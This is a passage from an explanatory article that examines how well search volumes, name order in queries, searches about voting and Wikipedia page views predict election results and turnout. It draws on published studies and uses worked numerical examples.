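| Five-way | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 |

In each pair of races, the most-searched contender wins in one race and loses in the other, so searches don't help pick the winner. A regression across all 14 contenders still has a slope of 0.74 and an R-squared of 0.60, both close to Erokhin's results.

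The example exaggerates the effect because its races are close. Erokhin's data include 9 two-way races, 11 three-way, 3 four-way and 19 five-way, and vote shares vary far more within those races than in the example. A rough calculation from his published statistics suggests that race size alone would produce a slope of about 0.24 and an R-squared of about 0.05. Most of the correlation must therefore come from differences between contenders in the same race.

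Some of those differences are easy to predict without searches. The 42 elections include those in Russia, Rwanda and Azerbaijan, where Vladimir Putin, Paul Kagame and Ilham Aliyev officially won with 88%, 99% and 92% of the vote against much less prominent opponents. A long-serving president would be expected to get more searches and more votes than such opponents. Erokhin also includes Pakistan's presidential election, in which only members of parliament and the provincial assemblies vote. He does not report how the correlation changes without such cases, or how often the most-searched contender won.

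Erokhin also chose the top five contenders by their actual results, whereas a forecaster would have had to guess which small parties to include. He acknowledges this look-ahead and calls the study descriptive, not predictive. He leaves out-of-sample tests and comparisons with polls to future work.

Even taken at face value, the relationship is too loose to predict American elections. His statistics imply that the regression typically misses a contender's vote share by about 15 percentage points, while Trump beat Harris in 2024 by about 1.5 points. If two candidates each have half of the searches, the regression gives each about 42% of the vote and leaves the rest unassigned.

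## Why does the number of searches differ from what searchers feel?

A candidate's search count depends on how many people there are in each group of voters and on how often the people in each group search:

searches for A = n₁ × r₁ + n₂ × r₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of people in the first group, and r₁ is the average number of times each of them searches for A. An election depends on the sizes of the groups, but Google Trends shows only the total. A candidate can therefore lead in searches without having the most supporters, if enough non-supporters look the candidate up.

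Suppose 45 people support A and 55 support B. Everyone searches for A once. B's supporters search for B an average of 0.6 times each, and A's supporters search for B an average of 0.3 times each.

| | People | Searches for A | Searches for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's supporters | 45 | 45 × 1 = 45 | 45 × 0.3 = 13.5 |
| B's supporters | 55 | 55 × 1 = 55 | 55 × 0.6 = 33 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 46.5 |

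Candidate A gets 68% of the searches but 45% of the votes, and loses to candidate B. More than half of the searches for A come from people who vote for B.

For search shares to match vote shares at every level of support, nobody can look up the candidate they oppose, and both sides must search for their own candidate equally often. Picking the winner is easier. Suppose all voters search s times for the candidate they support and t times for the other one. If a fraction v of voters support A, then A's share of the searches is

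(t + v × (s − t)) ÷ (s + t)

Suppose 60% of voters support candidate A, and every voter searches twice for the candidate they support and once for the opponent. A then gets (2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4) ÷ 3 = 53% of the searches, a smaller lead than A has in support. If voters search equally for both candidates, each candidate gets half of the searches, however popular they are. If voters search more for the candidate they oppose, the loser gets more searches. This could be one reason the less-searched candidate won most of the 2008 and 2010 congressional races in which both candidates had search data. Granka's assumption that "positive queries outweigh the negative" amounts to assuming that voters search more for the candidate they support.

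The formula also helps explain why search counts fluctuate during a campaign while support stays fairly steady. If two of B's 55 supporters switch to A, A's share of searches rises by only 0.3 percentage points. If a debate makes everyone search for A 10% more, A's share rises by 2 points, even though nobody has changed sides.

### Why people look up a politician

The most direct evidence on motives comes from Germany. *How affect shapes online information seeking about political actors* (Puschmann, Rauxloh and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 months of web browsing records from 1,863 people with surveys of the same people's opinions of 11 well-known politicians. People who strongly disliked a politician had 54% higher odds of searching for that politician than people with neutral feelings, and people who strongly liked the politician had 49% higher odds. The gap between the two figures is small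 enough to be chance. Supporting the politician's party made no clear difference to the odds after accounting for these feelings and interest in politics.

If those odds were search rates, s would be about 1.49 and t about 1.54, and a candidate with 60% support would get just under half of the searches. This is a rough illustration, because the study measured whether people ever searched for a politician, not how often, and German elections have more than two sides. People may also have come to dislike a politician because of what they found. Still, if dislike leads to about as many searches as liking does, a count of searches probably couldn't measure support.

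The balance also varied between politicians. Strong liking predicted searches especially well for Sahra Wagenknecht, then a leading figure in the Left party, so a single correction for hostile searches would not work for every politician.

Puschmann and colleagues found that 27% of the people they tracked searched for a politician or party, and that these people tended to be more interested in politics. Olaf Scholz, then chancellor, was the most-searched politician, with 19% of the searches for the 11 politicians. Alice Weidel of the far-right AfD came last with 1%. Yet participants who changed how they intended to vote most often moved to the AfD.

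American search records show a similar mixture of motives. Weber, Garimella and Borra (*Mining Web Query Logs to Analyze Political Issues*, 2012) studied Yahoo searches from July 2011 to January 2012 that led to a click on one of 1,099 political blogs. They scored each query from 0 (clicks only on right-leaning blogs) to 1 (clicks only on left-leaning blogs). Because some blogs get far more visitors than others, they first divided each query's clicks on each side by that side's total clicks. Suppose left-leaning blogs get a million clicks and right-leaning blogs get half a million. A query that leads to 200 clicks on the left and 300 on the right has 0.02% of the left's clicks and 0.06% of the right's, so it scores about 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.06) = 0.25.

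"Obama accomplishments" scored 0.86 and "obama gaffes list" scored 0.01. In Google Trends, both count as searches for Obama.

Queries about Democratic politicians had an average score of 0.44, compared with 0.59 for all queries, so they came disproportionately from readers of right-leaning blogs. Weber and colleagues describe this as interest in "the other side" and say it works in both directions, but their scores support this only for queries about Democrats. Queries about Republicans averaged 0.54, further left than queries about Democrats but slightly to the right of the average query.

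The kind of person searching for a name can also change quickly. The score for "joe biden" rose from 0.12 to 0.98 between one nine-week period and the next. The change may reflect fairly few searches, since a query needed only 50 in each period to qualify. But a forecaster who correctly concluded in summer that searches for Biden came mostly from opponents would have been wrong by autumn.

These results describe readers of political blogs, who are probably more partisan than the average voter. But the scores do seem to reflect voting. *Political Insights* (Borra and Weber, 2012) compared searchers' zip codes with election results and found that the leaning of the blogs people read correlated well with how they were likely to vote. According to Granka, the same research found that both sides searched for "Obama", "abortion" and "health care".

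### The map of 2016

In 2016, people searched for Trump twice as often as for Clinton. This could have been because Trump's supporters searched for him a great deal, or because Clinton's supporters looked him up too. If his own supporters had made most of the extra searches, his search lead should not have been largest in Vermont and California, both of which he lost by more than 25 percentage points.

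Gabriel and Stephens-Davidowitz thought that many people who planned to vote for Clinton were anxiously looking up Trump's chances. This is an interpretation, because they had no record of how individual searchers voted, but it fits the map well. If they were right, a rise in searches about Trump could have come from good polls for him, bad polls for him, or anything else that worried Clinton's supporters.

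Gabriel and Stephens-Davidowitz also considered counting only searches that state a feeling, such as "I love Trump" or "I hate Clinton", but these were too rare to predict the result. Even a large number of hostile searches can mislead, because a minority of voters may make most of them. Alabama had a huge number of negative searches about Trump, although he was almost certain to win the state. Gabriel and Stephens-Davidowitz suspected that Black voters made many of these searches. If 30% of a state's voters each make two hostile searches and the other 70% make none, there are 60 hostile searches per 100 voters, but the candidate can still win by a wide margin.

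### News, worry and curiosity

Many searches follow the news and have little to do with supporting or opposing anyone. *Capturing Curiosity* found that Google searches about health care, global warming and terrorism rose and fell with the *New York Times*'s coverage of those topics. Weber and colleagues saw that searches also follow individual remarks. On 18 November 2011, Newt Gingrich, who was seeking the Republican nomination for president, proposed that some schools replace their unionized janitors with one master janitor and paid students. The next week, "gingrich janitor" was among the fastest-rising political queries. Some searchers may have liked the idea and others thought it absurd.

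In *The Google voter*, Trevisan, Hoskins and colleagues (2018) found search spikes suggesting that seemingly trivial events in American campaigns led voters to look up related policies. They did not find this in Britain, so the way searches respond to campaigns in one country may not hold in another.

Worry is another common motive for searching. *Using Google Trends to Measure Issue Salience for Hard-to-Survey Populations* used searches to track immigrants' fears of deportation and found that they rose in response to a strict Arizona immigration law and to the policies under discussion after Trump's election. Fear is a reasonable explanation for these searches, but Google Trends does not identify immigrants, and the same events were also in the news, so some of the searches probably came from people in no danger of deportation.

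Other people just want to know what a word means. After the midterm elections of November 2026, "habibi meaning" was among the top American searches (Hindustan Times, *‘Habibi meaning’ and ‘Blue wave 2026’ among top Google searches in US*, 2026). The word, an Arabic term of affection, had come up in connection with Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan. In Germany, people looked up Finance Minister Christian Lindner's wedding and photos of a young Markus Söder, the premier of Bavaria. Just under a quarter of the searches that Puschmann and colleagues classified were only a politician's name, which doesn't show why the person searched.

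Granka lists the most common American searches containing each candidate's name. In 2012, Obama's top ten included "obama speech", "michelle obama" and "obama polls", and Romney's included "romney debate" and "ann romney". None of the 20 queries expressed an opinion. Three of Obama's also contained Romney's name, and four of Romney's contained Obama's. Google Trends counts such a query for both candidates, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it is. (The order in which people type the two names may be informative, but a count of each name ignores it.)

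### What searches measure better

Searches are better at showing which issues are on people's minds, which political scientists call issue salience, than how people feel about them. Mellon (2014), in *Internet search data and issue salience*, compared weekly American searches with a Gallup poll question that asks people to name the country's most important problem. Searches worked as a measure of salience for fuel prices, the economy, immigration and terrorism, but less well for other issues.

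A poll question about the most important problem is a more suitable test of search volume than an election, because the question, like search volume, measures attention. People who want more immigration and people who want less may both call it the most important problem and search for news about it. A campaign can infer from a rise in those searches that voters care about immigration, but not which policy they want.

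Search data need to be checked against a poll because nobody outside Google knows who is searching. Mellon (2013), in *Where and When Can We Use Google Trends to Measure Issue Salience?*, likens unchecked search data to a large set of surveys with no information about whom the pollsters interviewed or how they weighted the answers.

Searches can also reflect what people know. *Assessing Criterion Validity of Using Internet Searches as a Measure of Public Attention* compared searches about three US Supreme Court cases with a telephone survey of whether people had heard of the decisions. Searches predicted awareness in two of the three statistical models.

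Attention to one problem may reduce attention to another. In *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle*, Kahn and Kotchen (2010) found that when a state's unemployment rate rose, people there searched more for "unemployment" and less for "global warming". The searches alone can't show whether people had become less convinced that the climate was warming or just had more urgent things to look up. Kahn and Kotchen also used two other sources of data.

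### Does adding sentiment help?

If hostile searches are the problem, one possible solution is to separate them from favorable ones. Gayo-Avello and colleagues tested this idea on the six close 2010 Senate races for which they had also counted tweets. Tweets should be easier to classify than searches, because people often write them to express an opinion.

A program looked up the words of each tweet in a list of positive and negative words and labelled the tweet positive, negative or neutral. Candidate A's estimated share of the vote was then

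(positive tweets about A + negative tweets about B) ÷ all positive and negative tweets about either

Suppose candidate A has 300 positive, 500 negative and 200 neutral tweets, and candidate B has 150 positive, 50 negative and 100 neutral ones. By volume, A has 1,000 of the 1,300 tweets, or 77%. A sentiment formula adds A's 300 positive tweets to B's 50 negative ones and divides by the 1,000 tweets that aren't neutral, which gives A 35%. This counts every negative tweet about B as a vote for A, although the person who wrote it might not vote at all.

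The table shows the Democrat's share of the two-candidate vote in each race, in per cent, with the estimates from tweets.

| State | Result | Tweet volume | Tweet sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 47.6 | 53.9 | 46.5 |
| Colorado | 50.9 | 26.3 | 63.3 |
| Nevada | 53.1 | 51.2 | 48.4 |
| California | 54.1 | 57.9 | 47.8 |
| Kentucky | 44.3 | 4.7 | 43.1 |
| Delaware | 58.6 | 32.1 | 38.8 |
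| Mean absolute error | | 17.1 | 7.6 |
| Winners right | | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Adding sentiment cut the average error by more than half but did not increase the number of winners predicted correctly. It corrected the predictions for Massachusetts and Colorado but made those for Nevada and California wrong.

Even the smaller error is less impressive than it looks, because the races were close and any method that gives estimates near 50% does fairly well. Guessing 50% in every race, without using Twitter, would have given an average error of 4.1 points. The sentiment formula tends to give estimates near 50% even if the labels are meaningless. If the program labelled tweets positive or negative by tossing a coin, about half of A's tweets and half of B's would count for A, so the estimate would be about 50% whichever candidate had more tweets.

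Gayo-Avello and colleagues labelled 2,259 tweets from Massachusetts by hand and found that the program's labels matched theirs only slightly more often than random labels would have. The program also labelled as negative only 37% of the tweets in a smear campaign against Martha Coakley, the Democratic candidate there. The lower error may therefore come mostly from estimates closer to 50%, rather than from detecting what people felt.

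Later programs classify language much more accurately than a word list from 2010, so better labels might improve the estimates from tweets. They would help less with searches, because a search like "obama debate" doesn't express an opinion.

Weber and colleagues tried to measure the sentiment of the pages a search leads to by scoring the sentences in the top ten results for each query. Right-leaning queries tended to return more negative sentences, but the correlation was only about 0.1. Some scores were plainly wrong. For example, "missing teen" was scored as positive because several results were about Miss Teen beauty pageants. The method also measures how other people write about a subject, and supporters and opponents who type the same words mostly get the same pages.

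### Fearing a recession and filing a claim

Economic searches have the same problem, but it is much smaller for searches about filing an unemployment claim than for vaguer ones. Someone who looks up "recession" may be afraid of one or may be writing a school essay.

Suppose 1,000 people in a state lose their jobs in an ordinary week, and a million others don't. Those who lose their jobs make two searches each about filing a claim and 0.05 searches for "recession". The others make 0.0005 searches about filing and 0.01 for "recession". The totals are:

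| | Searches about filing | Searches for "recession" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 2,500 | 10,050 |
| Twice as many people lose their jobs | 4,500 | 10,100 |
| News reports double everyone else's searches | 3,000 | 20,050 |

When job losses double, searches about filing for unemployment benefits rise by 80% and searches for "recession" by 0.5%. When news coverage doubles searches by people who haven't lost their jobs, searches about filing rise by 20% and searches for "recession" roughly double. A researcher nowcasting unemployment claims therefore needs searches about filing, though searches for "recession" may be more useful for measuring fear.

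Da, Engelberg and Gao built an index of economic fear in *The Sum of All FEARS* (2015). FEARS stands for Financial and Economic Attitudes Revealed by Search. They began with economic words that have a positive or negative tone, added related searches, and removed those that had too little data or were unrelated to the economy, which left 118 search terms.

For each term, they calculated the change in searches since the day before, subtracted the change that was normal for that weekday and time of year, and divided the result by the size of the term's usual fluctuations. Suppose searches for "recession" rise by 25% on a Monday, when they normally rise by 15%, and their usual fluctuation is 20%. The adjusted change is (25 − 15) ÷ 20 = 0.5. Without the division, the terms with the most erratic search volume would dominate the index.

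Every six months, Da, Engelberg and Gao chose the 30 terms that had risen most reliably on days when American share prices fell, and averaged their adjusted changes to form the index. They chose the terms using only earlier data, which avoids one common form of look-ahead bias. Someone who searches for "gold prices" could be afraid of a crash or hoping to sell a necklace, and the words don't show which, so Da, Engelberg and Gao inferred fear from what share prices had done when people made those searches.

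Between 2004 and 2011, share prices tended to fall on days when the index rose, then recover over the next few days. A rise in the index also predicted temporarily larger price swings and a shift of investors' money from stock funds to bond funds. The same-day fall is weak evidence, since a bad day on the stock market makes people look up recessions. The recovery is more interesting because it suggests that frightened investors had pushed prices too low. But the index predicts investors' behavior over a few days, and the study does not test whether a recession follows.

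Moon and Barlev describe a study in which psychologists compared British searches for topics such as sadness, stress and boredom with national polls of how people reported feeling, then combined the topics into a measure of well-being. The polls gave the psychologists a reason to treat those searches as a sign of mood.

It would be difficult to test searches about candidates in the same way. Da, Engelberg and Gao could compare searches with share prices on well over a thousand trading days. A researcher who wants to know whether searches for a presidential candidate reflect support has only six election results to compare them with, and the candidates were different in most of them. Polls provide more frequent data, but a forecaster who needs polls to interpret the searches might do as well with the polls alone.

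### Small spikes in the news

News reports about Google Trends often leave out how many people searched. On Election Day in 2024, searches for "did Joe Biden drop out" rose sharply, more than three months after he had left the race. Fox 2 Detroit's *'Did Joe Biden drop out?' Google searches spiked in key states* concluded that a significant number of voters were still unsure whether he was running, but also reported that Google had not released the number of searches.

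A spike on a Google Trends graph doesn't show that many people searched, because the graph doesn't give the number of searches. Every graph peaks at 100, so a query that goes from 50 searches a day to 5,000 looks the same as one that goes from 50,000 to 5 million. About 155 million Americans voted in 2024. If 5,000 of them had searched for whether Biden had dropped out, they would have been about one in 31,000 voters. The true number may have been much larger, but the graph can't show that.

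Some people who typed the question may already have known that Biden had withdrawn. They may have wanted to know when or why, or they may have read that others were searching for it and tried the search themselves.

A similar story appeared about "how do I change my vote". Latin Times reported that the search rate was highest in Iowa and also high in other states that Trump won, including Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska and Alabama. This is weak evidence that Trump's voters regretted their choice, because the searches peaked at 7 a.m. on Election Day, before anyone knew the result, and dropped after news organizations declared Trump the winner. Trump also won 31 of the 50 states, so several of them could easily appear on such a list by chance. And because the index measures a query's share of all searches in a state, a few extra queries can put a small state near the top.

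A reporter can roughly gauge the size of a spike by adding a common search to the same graph. If people made 5 million searches for "Kamala Harris" that day and 5,000 for "did Joe Biden drop out", the line for the Biden search would peak at 0.1 on Google Trends' 100-point scale, which rounds to zero.

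## Which political searches tell more than candidates' names?

Some political searches are easier to interpret than a candidate's name. People who look up "where to vote" probably mean to vote, and people who look for a yard sign probably want to put one up. Researchers have also learned more by comparing searches in a place with searches there at the previous election, which removes the effect of habits that stay the same. They have had the most success using such searches to correct polls rather than replace them, but the few forecasts they published before an election have a mixed record.

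### Searches about how to vote

Polls are bad at showing who will turn out. *Who Will Vote?* (Stephens-Davidowitz, 2013) cites a finding that 67% of people who end up not voting tell pollsters they are almost certain to vote. Stephens-Davidowitz proposes using searches for how to vote instead. Habitual voters rarely need to look this up, but their turnout is easy to predict anyway. Occasional voters are harder to predict and the most likely to search.

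For each state, he took the share of October searches that contained "vote" or "voting" and compared it with the share four years earlier:

change in searches = ln(share this October) − ln(share four years ago)

If the share of searches in one state rises from 0.10% to 0.12%, the change is ln(0.12) − ln(0.10) = 0.18. In the 2008 election, each unit of change was associated with a 0.135 rise in the logarithm of turnout, so this state's turnout would be about 2.5% higher than if searches had stayed the same, for example 61.5% of eligible voters instead of 60%.

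He used October searches so that a forecast could come out before the election. Adding the first days of November did not improve the fit, although searches jump just before the vote. A quarter of the October 2012 searches also contained "early" and a fifth contained "register" or "registration", so some of the increase could come from regular voters switching to early voting. But when he added changes in registration and early voting to the 2008 model, the link between searches and turnout hardly changed.

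The change in searches accounted for 21% of the differences between states in how turnout changed from 2004 to 2008, and 43% from 2006 to 2010. These figures cover 46 states, leaving out California, Virginia, Vermont and Delaware because their search rates for most words jumped in January 2011, when Google improved how it locates searches.

### The turnout forecasts of 2012

On the morning of 6 November 2012, Stephens-Davidowitz posted his turnout forecasts for that day's election on his website. The share of searches that were about voting had fallen across the country since 2008. He had often seen national changes in search data that meant nothing, so he assumed that national turnout would stay the same and forecast only which states' turnout would rise or fall.

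The national decline mattered. He had forecast higher turnout in 17 states, but it was flat in Nevada and fell in the other 16.

Turnout fell by 1% or less in Nevada, Utah, Maryland and Louisiana, the four states with the largest forecast rises. Most states had larger falls, and the average was about 5%. But the forecast for Alaska was a 3% rise, and turnout there fell by 14%. The largest forecast fall was 8%, in Mississippi, where turnout fell by 2%.

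His published figures allow a comparison with the simplest baseline, which assumes that every state would repeat its 2008 turnout. The average error is about 5.6% for the forecasts and 5.5% for the baseline. Much of that error comes from the national fall in turnout. If both had accounted for the fall exactly, the errors would have been about 2.9% for the forecasts and 3.0% for the baseline, so searches added almost nothing in the average state.

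The turnout forecasts did better in large states. The R-squared between forecast and actual changes is 0.06 with states weighted equally and 0.25 with states weighted by population. The forecasts also overstated the differences between states, perhaps because the weight on searches came from the 2010 midterms, when turnout varied much more than it does in presidential years.

Many of the errors recurred, with searches tending to underpredict turnout in 2012 in the same states as in 2008 and 2010. Comparing a state's searches with its own earlier searches corrects for a constant habit, such as always searching more for "vote", but not for a growing one. Adding each state's earlier errors to the equation, along with a marker for Hurricane Sandy that made little difference, raised the adjusted R-squared from 0.04 to 0.29. This adjustment came after the election, so it shows how the method might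 improve, not how well it worked.

### Forecasting who would vote

Stephens-Davidowitz also used searches about voting to forecast the make-up of the electorate. He compared these searches across media markets, which are areas that share the same local television stations. If they rise most in markets with many Black residents, for example, Black turnout will probably rise. Searches did rise most in those markets in 2008, but he found this only after the election. In 2012 he published his forecast before the election. The table compares the forecast for each group's share of voters, in per cent, with the results from exit polls.

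| Group | 2008 | Forecast for 2012 | Result in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Hispanic | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| White evangelical | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Other religion | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Aged 18–29 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| Aged 65 and over | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Five of the six forecasts were right to the nearest percentage point. Repeating the 2008 figures would have got three right. One of the two extra successes, the Hispanic share, came from population growth, not searches. The other came from a rise in searches in places with many members of "other" religions, mostly Mormons like Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate.

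The most useful forecast was probably that Black voters' share of the electorate would not change. In heavily Black areas, searches about voting were as high, relative to other areas, as they had been in 2008. Many pollsters had assumed that the Black share would drop back after Barack Obama's first election, so they underestimated his support.

### The order of the two names

Many people type both candidates' names into one query. In 2016, 12% of searches with "Trump" also contained "Clinton", and more than a quarter of searches with "Clinton" also contained "Trump". Gabriel and Stephens-Davidowitz found that people are more likely to put the candidate they support first, so "Trump Clinton polls" is more likely to come from a Trump supporter than "Clinton Trump polls" is.

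This avoids one problem with counting names, because every query contains both and it doesn't matter which candidate attracts more curiosity. But the signal may be faint. Suppose a fraction v of voters support A, and everyone puts their own candidate first with probability p. The share of queries with A first is

v × p + (1 − v) × (1 − p)

If p is 0.6, a rise in A's support from 45% to 55% raises the share only from 49% to 51%.

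A habit shared by both candidates' supporters could easily outweigh the effect of preference on name order. For example, Trump's name might come first in 49% of searches in one state and 51% in another where he has more support. If "Trump Clinton" simply sounds more natural, and everyone is 10 points more likely to type the names in that order, those shares become 59% and 61%. The national figure would then be misleading, but the two-point gap between the states would remain. The order of names should therefore be better at comparing states than at predicting the national winner.

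In 2004, 2008 and 2012, the candidate whose name came first in more of the searches naming both candidates won the most votes. Chance alone would produce that result one time in eight. The evidence from states is stronger, because Gabriel and Stephens-Davidowitz report a statistically significant link between the order of names in a state's searches and its vote. In 2012, Romney and Obama also each did better than the forecaster Nate Silver had predicted in the states where people most often put that candidate's name first. If that held up, it would be more useful than the link with the vote, since it's already well known which states lean Republican. Gabriel and Stephens-Davidowitz don't report how large the effects were, and they found both patterns after the elections.

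### Checking the 2016 calls

Before the 2016 election, Gabriel and Stephens-Davidowitz used both measures. In cities with large Black populations, searches about voting were lower than in 2008 and 2012, so they expected lower Black turnout. They thought this might help Trump do slightly better than expected in contested states such as Ohio and Florida. Based on the order of the candidates' names in searches, they suspected he would beat his polls in Iowa and Nevada.

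| Call | Before the vote | Result | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Black turnout | about 67% in 2012 | about 60% | yes |
| Trump beats polls in Ohio | ahead by about 3 points | won by 8 | yes |
| Trump beats polls in Florida | about level | won by 1 | yes, narrowly |
| Trump beats polls in Iowa | ahead by about 3 points | won by 9 | yes |
| Trump beats polls in Nevada | about level | lost by 2 | no |

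The order of names was right in four of five states, but a forecaster who guessed that Trump would beat his polls everywhere would have got the same four right, since he did so in most contested states that year. Nevada was one of the few where Clinton beat hers, and the order of names was wrong there. Searches about voting correctly predicted a fall in Black turnout, though that was also the natural guess once Obama was no longer on the ballot. Black turnout returned to about its 2004 level.

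Nationally, more searches put Trump's name before Clinton's than the reverse, but he lost the popular vote. Gabriel and Stephens-Davidowitz had warned that this might happen, because even some of Clinton's supporters might think of the contest as the "Trump-Clinton election".

They also doubted that white voters without a college degree would turn out in unusually high numbers, because searches about voting had not risen in less educated cities. But these searches don't show whether people who always vote are switching parties, and such switchers helped Trump win Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania.

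No independent researcher seems to have published a test of the order of candidates' names in searches since then. The 2020 and 2024 elections could be used for one, since Trump was on the ballot in both. The test would need a rule fixed in advance and the final polls as a baseline.

### Yard signs and partisan phrases

A search for a candidate's yard sign should indicate support, because few people want to advertise a candidate they dislike. Newswise's *Biden Leads Trump in Online Searches for Yard Signs* describes a study from New York University's Courant Institute in which Biden led these searches by 28% nationally in 2020 and was ahead in 35 states. Trump had led them across the country in 2016.

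The candidate who led in searches for campaign signs won the presidency in both elections, but the measure did badly at the state level in 2020. Picking the search leader in each state gets at least ten states wrong, while assuming that every state would vote as it had in 2016 gets only five wrong. One reason may be that some of Trump's supporters had kept their signs from 2016 and didn't need to search for new ones.

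Another approach is to count searches for phrases that one side uses more than the other. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) labels search phrases as Republican or Democratic and scores each state on how much its residents use each set, compared with residents of other states. The Republican score minus the Democratic score tends to be higher where more people vote Republican. This checks that the phrases are partisan but doesn't forecast anything, because a state's previous vote already shows which way it leans.

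### Racially charged searches and Obama's vote

Searches can also help to explain past elections. Obama won twice, but prejudice could still have lost him votes, and people are unlikely to admit prejudice to a pollster. In *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate*, Stephens-Davidowitz (2014) measured it by the share of an area's Google searches that contained a common racial slur against Black people. He did not count the spelling common in rap lyrics, which Google treats as a different word. The slur appeared in about as many searches as the word "Lakers", and a quarter of the searches containing it also contained "jokes".

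He used only searches from 2004 to 2007, because by 2008 some people were typing the slur together with Obama's name. Later searches could therefore have reflected dislike of Obama rather than earlier prejudice.

A word's search rate can be a good measure of what people in a place believe, even if many of them search the word for other reasons. The top search containing "God" is for the video game *God of War*, yet the word's search rate explains 65% of the variation between states in the share of people who believe in God. The slur's search rate correlated at 0.6 with the share of a state's white survey respondents who said they would ban interracial marriage.

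The study compares Obama with John Kerry, the white Democrat who ran in 2004, in 196 media markets that contain more than 99% of voters:

Obama's share in 2008 − Kerry's share in 2004 = b₀ + b₁ × slur search rate + controls

Here b₀ is the national swing towards the Democrats, and b₁ shows how much smaller the swing was where people searched for the slur more often. The controls are other things that could have changed an area's vote:

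- unemployment before each election, and whether a candidate came from the state
- which of nine regions of the country the area is in
- the age, education and ethnic make-up of its population, and its share of veterans and of subscribers to gun magazines
- its search rates for "African American", for the spelling used in rap and for a profanity, because people may search for the slur out of curiosity or because they swear a lot.

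With all of these included, an area whose slur search rate was one standard deviation higher gave Obama 1.78 percentage points less than otherwise expected. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.) The average area was 2.34 standard deviations above the lowest one, Laredo in Texas. That gives an estimated cost to Obama of

1.78 × 2.34 = 4.2 percentage points

of the national vote in 2008. The same calculation for 2012 gives 4.0 points. With different sets of controls, the estimates for 2008 run from 3.1 to 5.0 points, and those for 2012 from 3.2 to 6.0. Both headline figures are relative to a country in which everywhere is like Laredo, and they assume that prejudice cost Obama nothing there.

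The American Prospect suggested checking the result against studies that measure prejudice in other ways. Three survey-based studies estimated the vote loss at 2.0 to 2.7 points. Those estimates may be too low because people hide their prejudice in surveys, but the search estimate could also be too high.

In The New Republic's *How Many Votes Did Racism Cost Obama?*, the journalist Nate Cohn argued that much of the pattern was older than Obama's candidacy. Searches for the slur were most common in and around Appalachia, which had been moving away from the Democrats for years. Compared with the country as a whole, Ohio County in West Virginia moved towards the Republicans by an average of 4.9 points per election between 1992 and 2004, and by another 5.0 in 2008. Searches were least common in the West, where states tend to swing against whichever party holds the White House. A white liberal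 candidate might have produced a similar pattern.

Stephens-Davidowitz replied in his New Republic article *Yes, Racism Cost Obama Four Million Votes*. If areas with high slur search rates were turning against all Democrats, he argued, Democratic House candidates should have lost ground there too, but they had not. Controlling for earlier trends in the presidential vote hardly changed the result. He also pointed to 2007 and 2008 polls that matched different Democrats against the same Republicans. In states with high slur search rates, Obama did worse among white voters than Hillary Clinton or John Edwards.

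In *Long-Term Trends, Not Racism, Cost Obama Millions of Votes*, Cohn answered that Clinton and Edwards were the wrong comparison because both had unusual appeal in the South and Appalachia. He also found little relationship between the searches and Obama's performance once he left out Appalachia and the western states. He accepted that racism had probably cost Obama some votes, but not 4% of the total.

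The study's regional control only partly addresses this. It compares areas within the same region, and adding it barely changed the main result. But the regions are the Census Bureau's nine divisions, and Appalachia is spread over several of them, so a trend peculiar to Appalachia could remain. Cohn's objection casts more doubt on the estimate's size than on its direction, because the 4.2-point figure uses Obama's results in the least prejudiced areas, many of them in the West, as the benchmark for how he would have done everywhere without prejudice.

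These findings would not have helped anyone forecast Obama's vote. Before the 2008 election, nobody could have known how much weight to give the searches, since no Black candidate had ever been a major party's nominee for president. By 2012, the 2008 results already reflected whatever effect the searches captured. Across the 196 areas, the slur search rate did not correlate with the change in Obama's vote from 2008 to 2012, so a forecaster who started from the previous vote, as Granka did, would have gained nothing by adding the search rate.

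### Wikipedia page views

Wikipedia publishes the number of times people open each article, whereas Google Trends publishes only an index. The article on a politician with a common name is about only that person, but its views still measure attention rather than support.

In *Wikipedia traffic data and electoral prediction*, Yasseri and Bright (2015) expected people to look up parties they were thinking of switching to. They tested this on 59 party results from five countries in the 2009 and 2014 European Parliament elections. A party's share of Wikipedia page views in the week before the vote had almost no correlation with its vote share (0.05). The far-right British National Party in 2009 and the new left-wing party Podemos in Spain in 2014 had the most views in their countries, but neither came close to winning.

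Page views were more closely related to changes in a party's vote. A model based on newspaper coverage, incumbency and whether the party was new accounted for none of the change since the last election (adjusted R-squared of −0.02). Adding page views raised the adjusted R-squared to 0.24. Among established parties, a party with half its country's page views gained about 20 points more than a party with none. For new parties the difference was only about 8 points, presumably because many people look up a new party out of curiosity.

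They also compared views of the article about the election itself with turnout. The change in views between 2009 and 2014 correlated with the change in turnout at 0.72, but only after they removed Germany and the Czech Republic, two of the 14 countries, whose results they could not explain. This resembles the American finding about "vote" searches, though 12 countries are not much evidence.

*Wikipedia: A Challenger's Best Friend?* (Salem and Stephany, 2020) uses a year of Wikipedia page views for 1,755 candidates in the 2016 and 2018 American congressional elections. In races where every candidate had an article, the one with the most views won about 70% of the time. That is much better than the 40% to 43% for Google searches in 2008 and 2010, though those were different elections. It is worse than picking the incumbent, since more than 90% of the members of Congress who sought re-election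 in 2016 and 2018 won.

Page views were more informative about challengers than about incumbents. In House races, a 10-point larger share of the views went with about 2 points more of the vote for a challenger, but only 0.5 points more for an incumbent. Incumbents still had more views on average, so people also look up candidates they already know. Salem and Stephany think that views of a challenger's page more often come from potential voters, and views of an incumbent's from people who are just curious. They also found that page views tracked the vote less closely for candidates who were on television more.

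Their final model predicts whether a challenger wins from three yes-or-no facts: whether the opponent is an incumbent, whether the challenger raised more money, and whether the challenger had more page views. It gives these probabilities of winning:

| Opponent | Money | Fewer page views | More page views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | challenger raised less | 2% | 8% |
| Incumbent | challenger raised more | 18% | 42% |
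| Not an incumbent | challenger raised less | 16% | 39% |
| Not an incumbent | challenger raised more | 64% | 85% |

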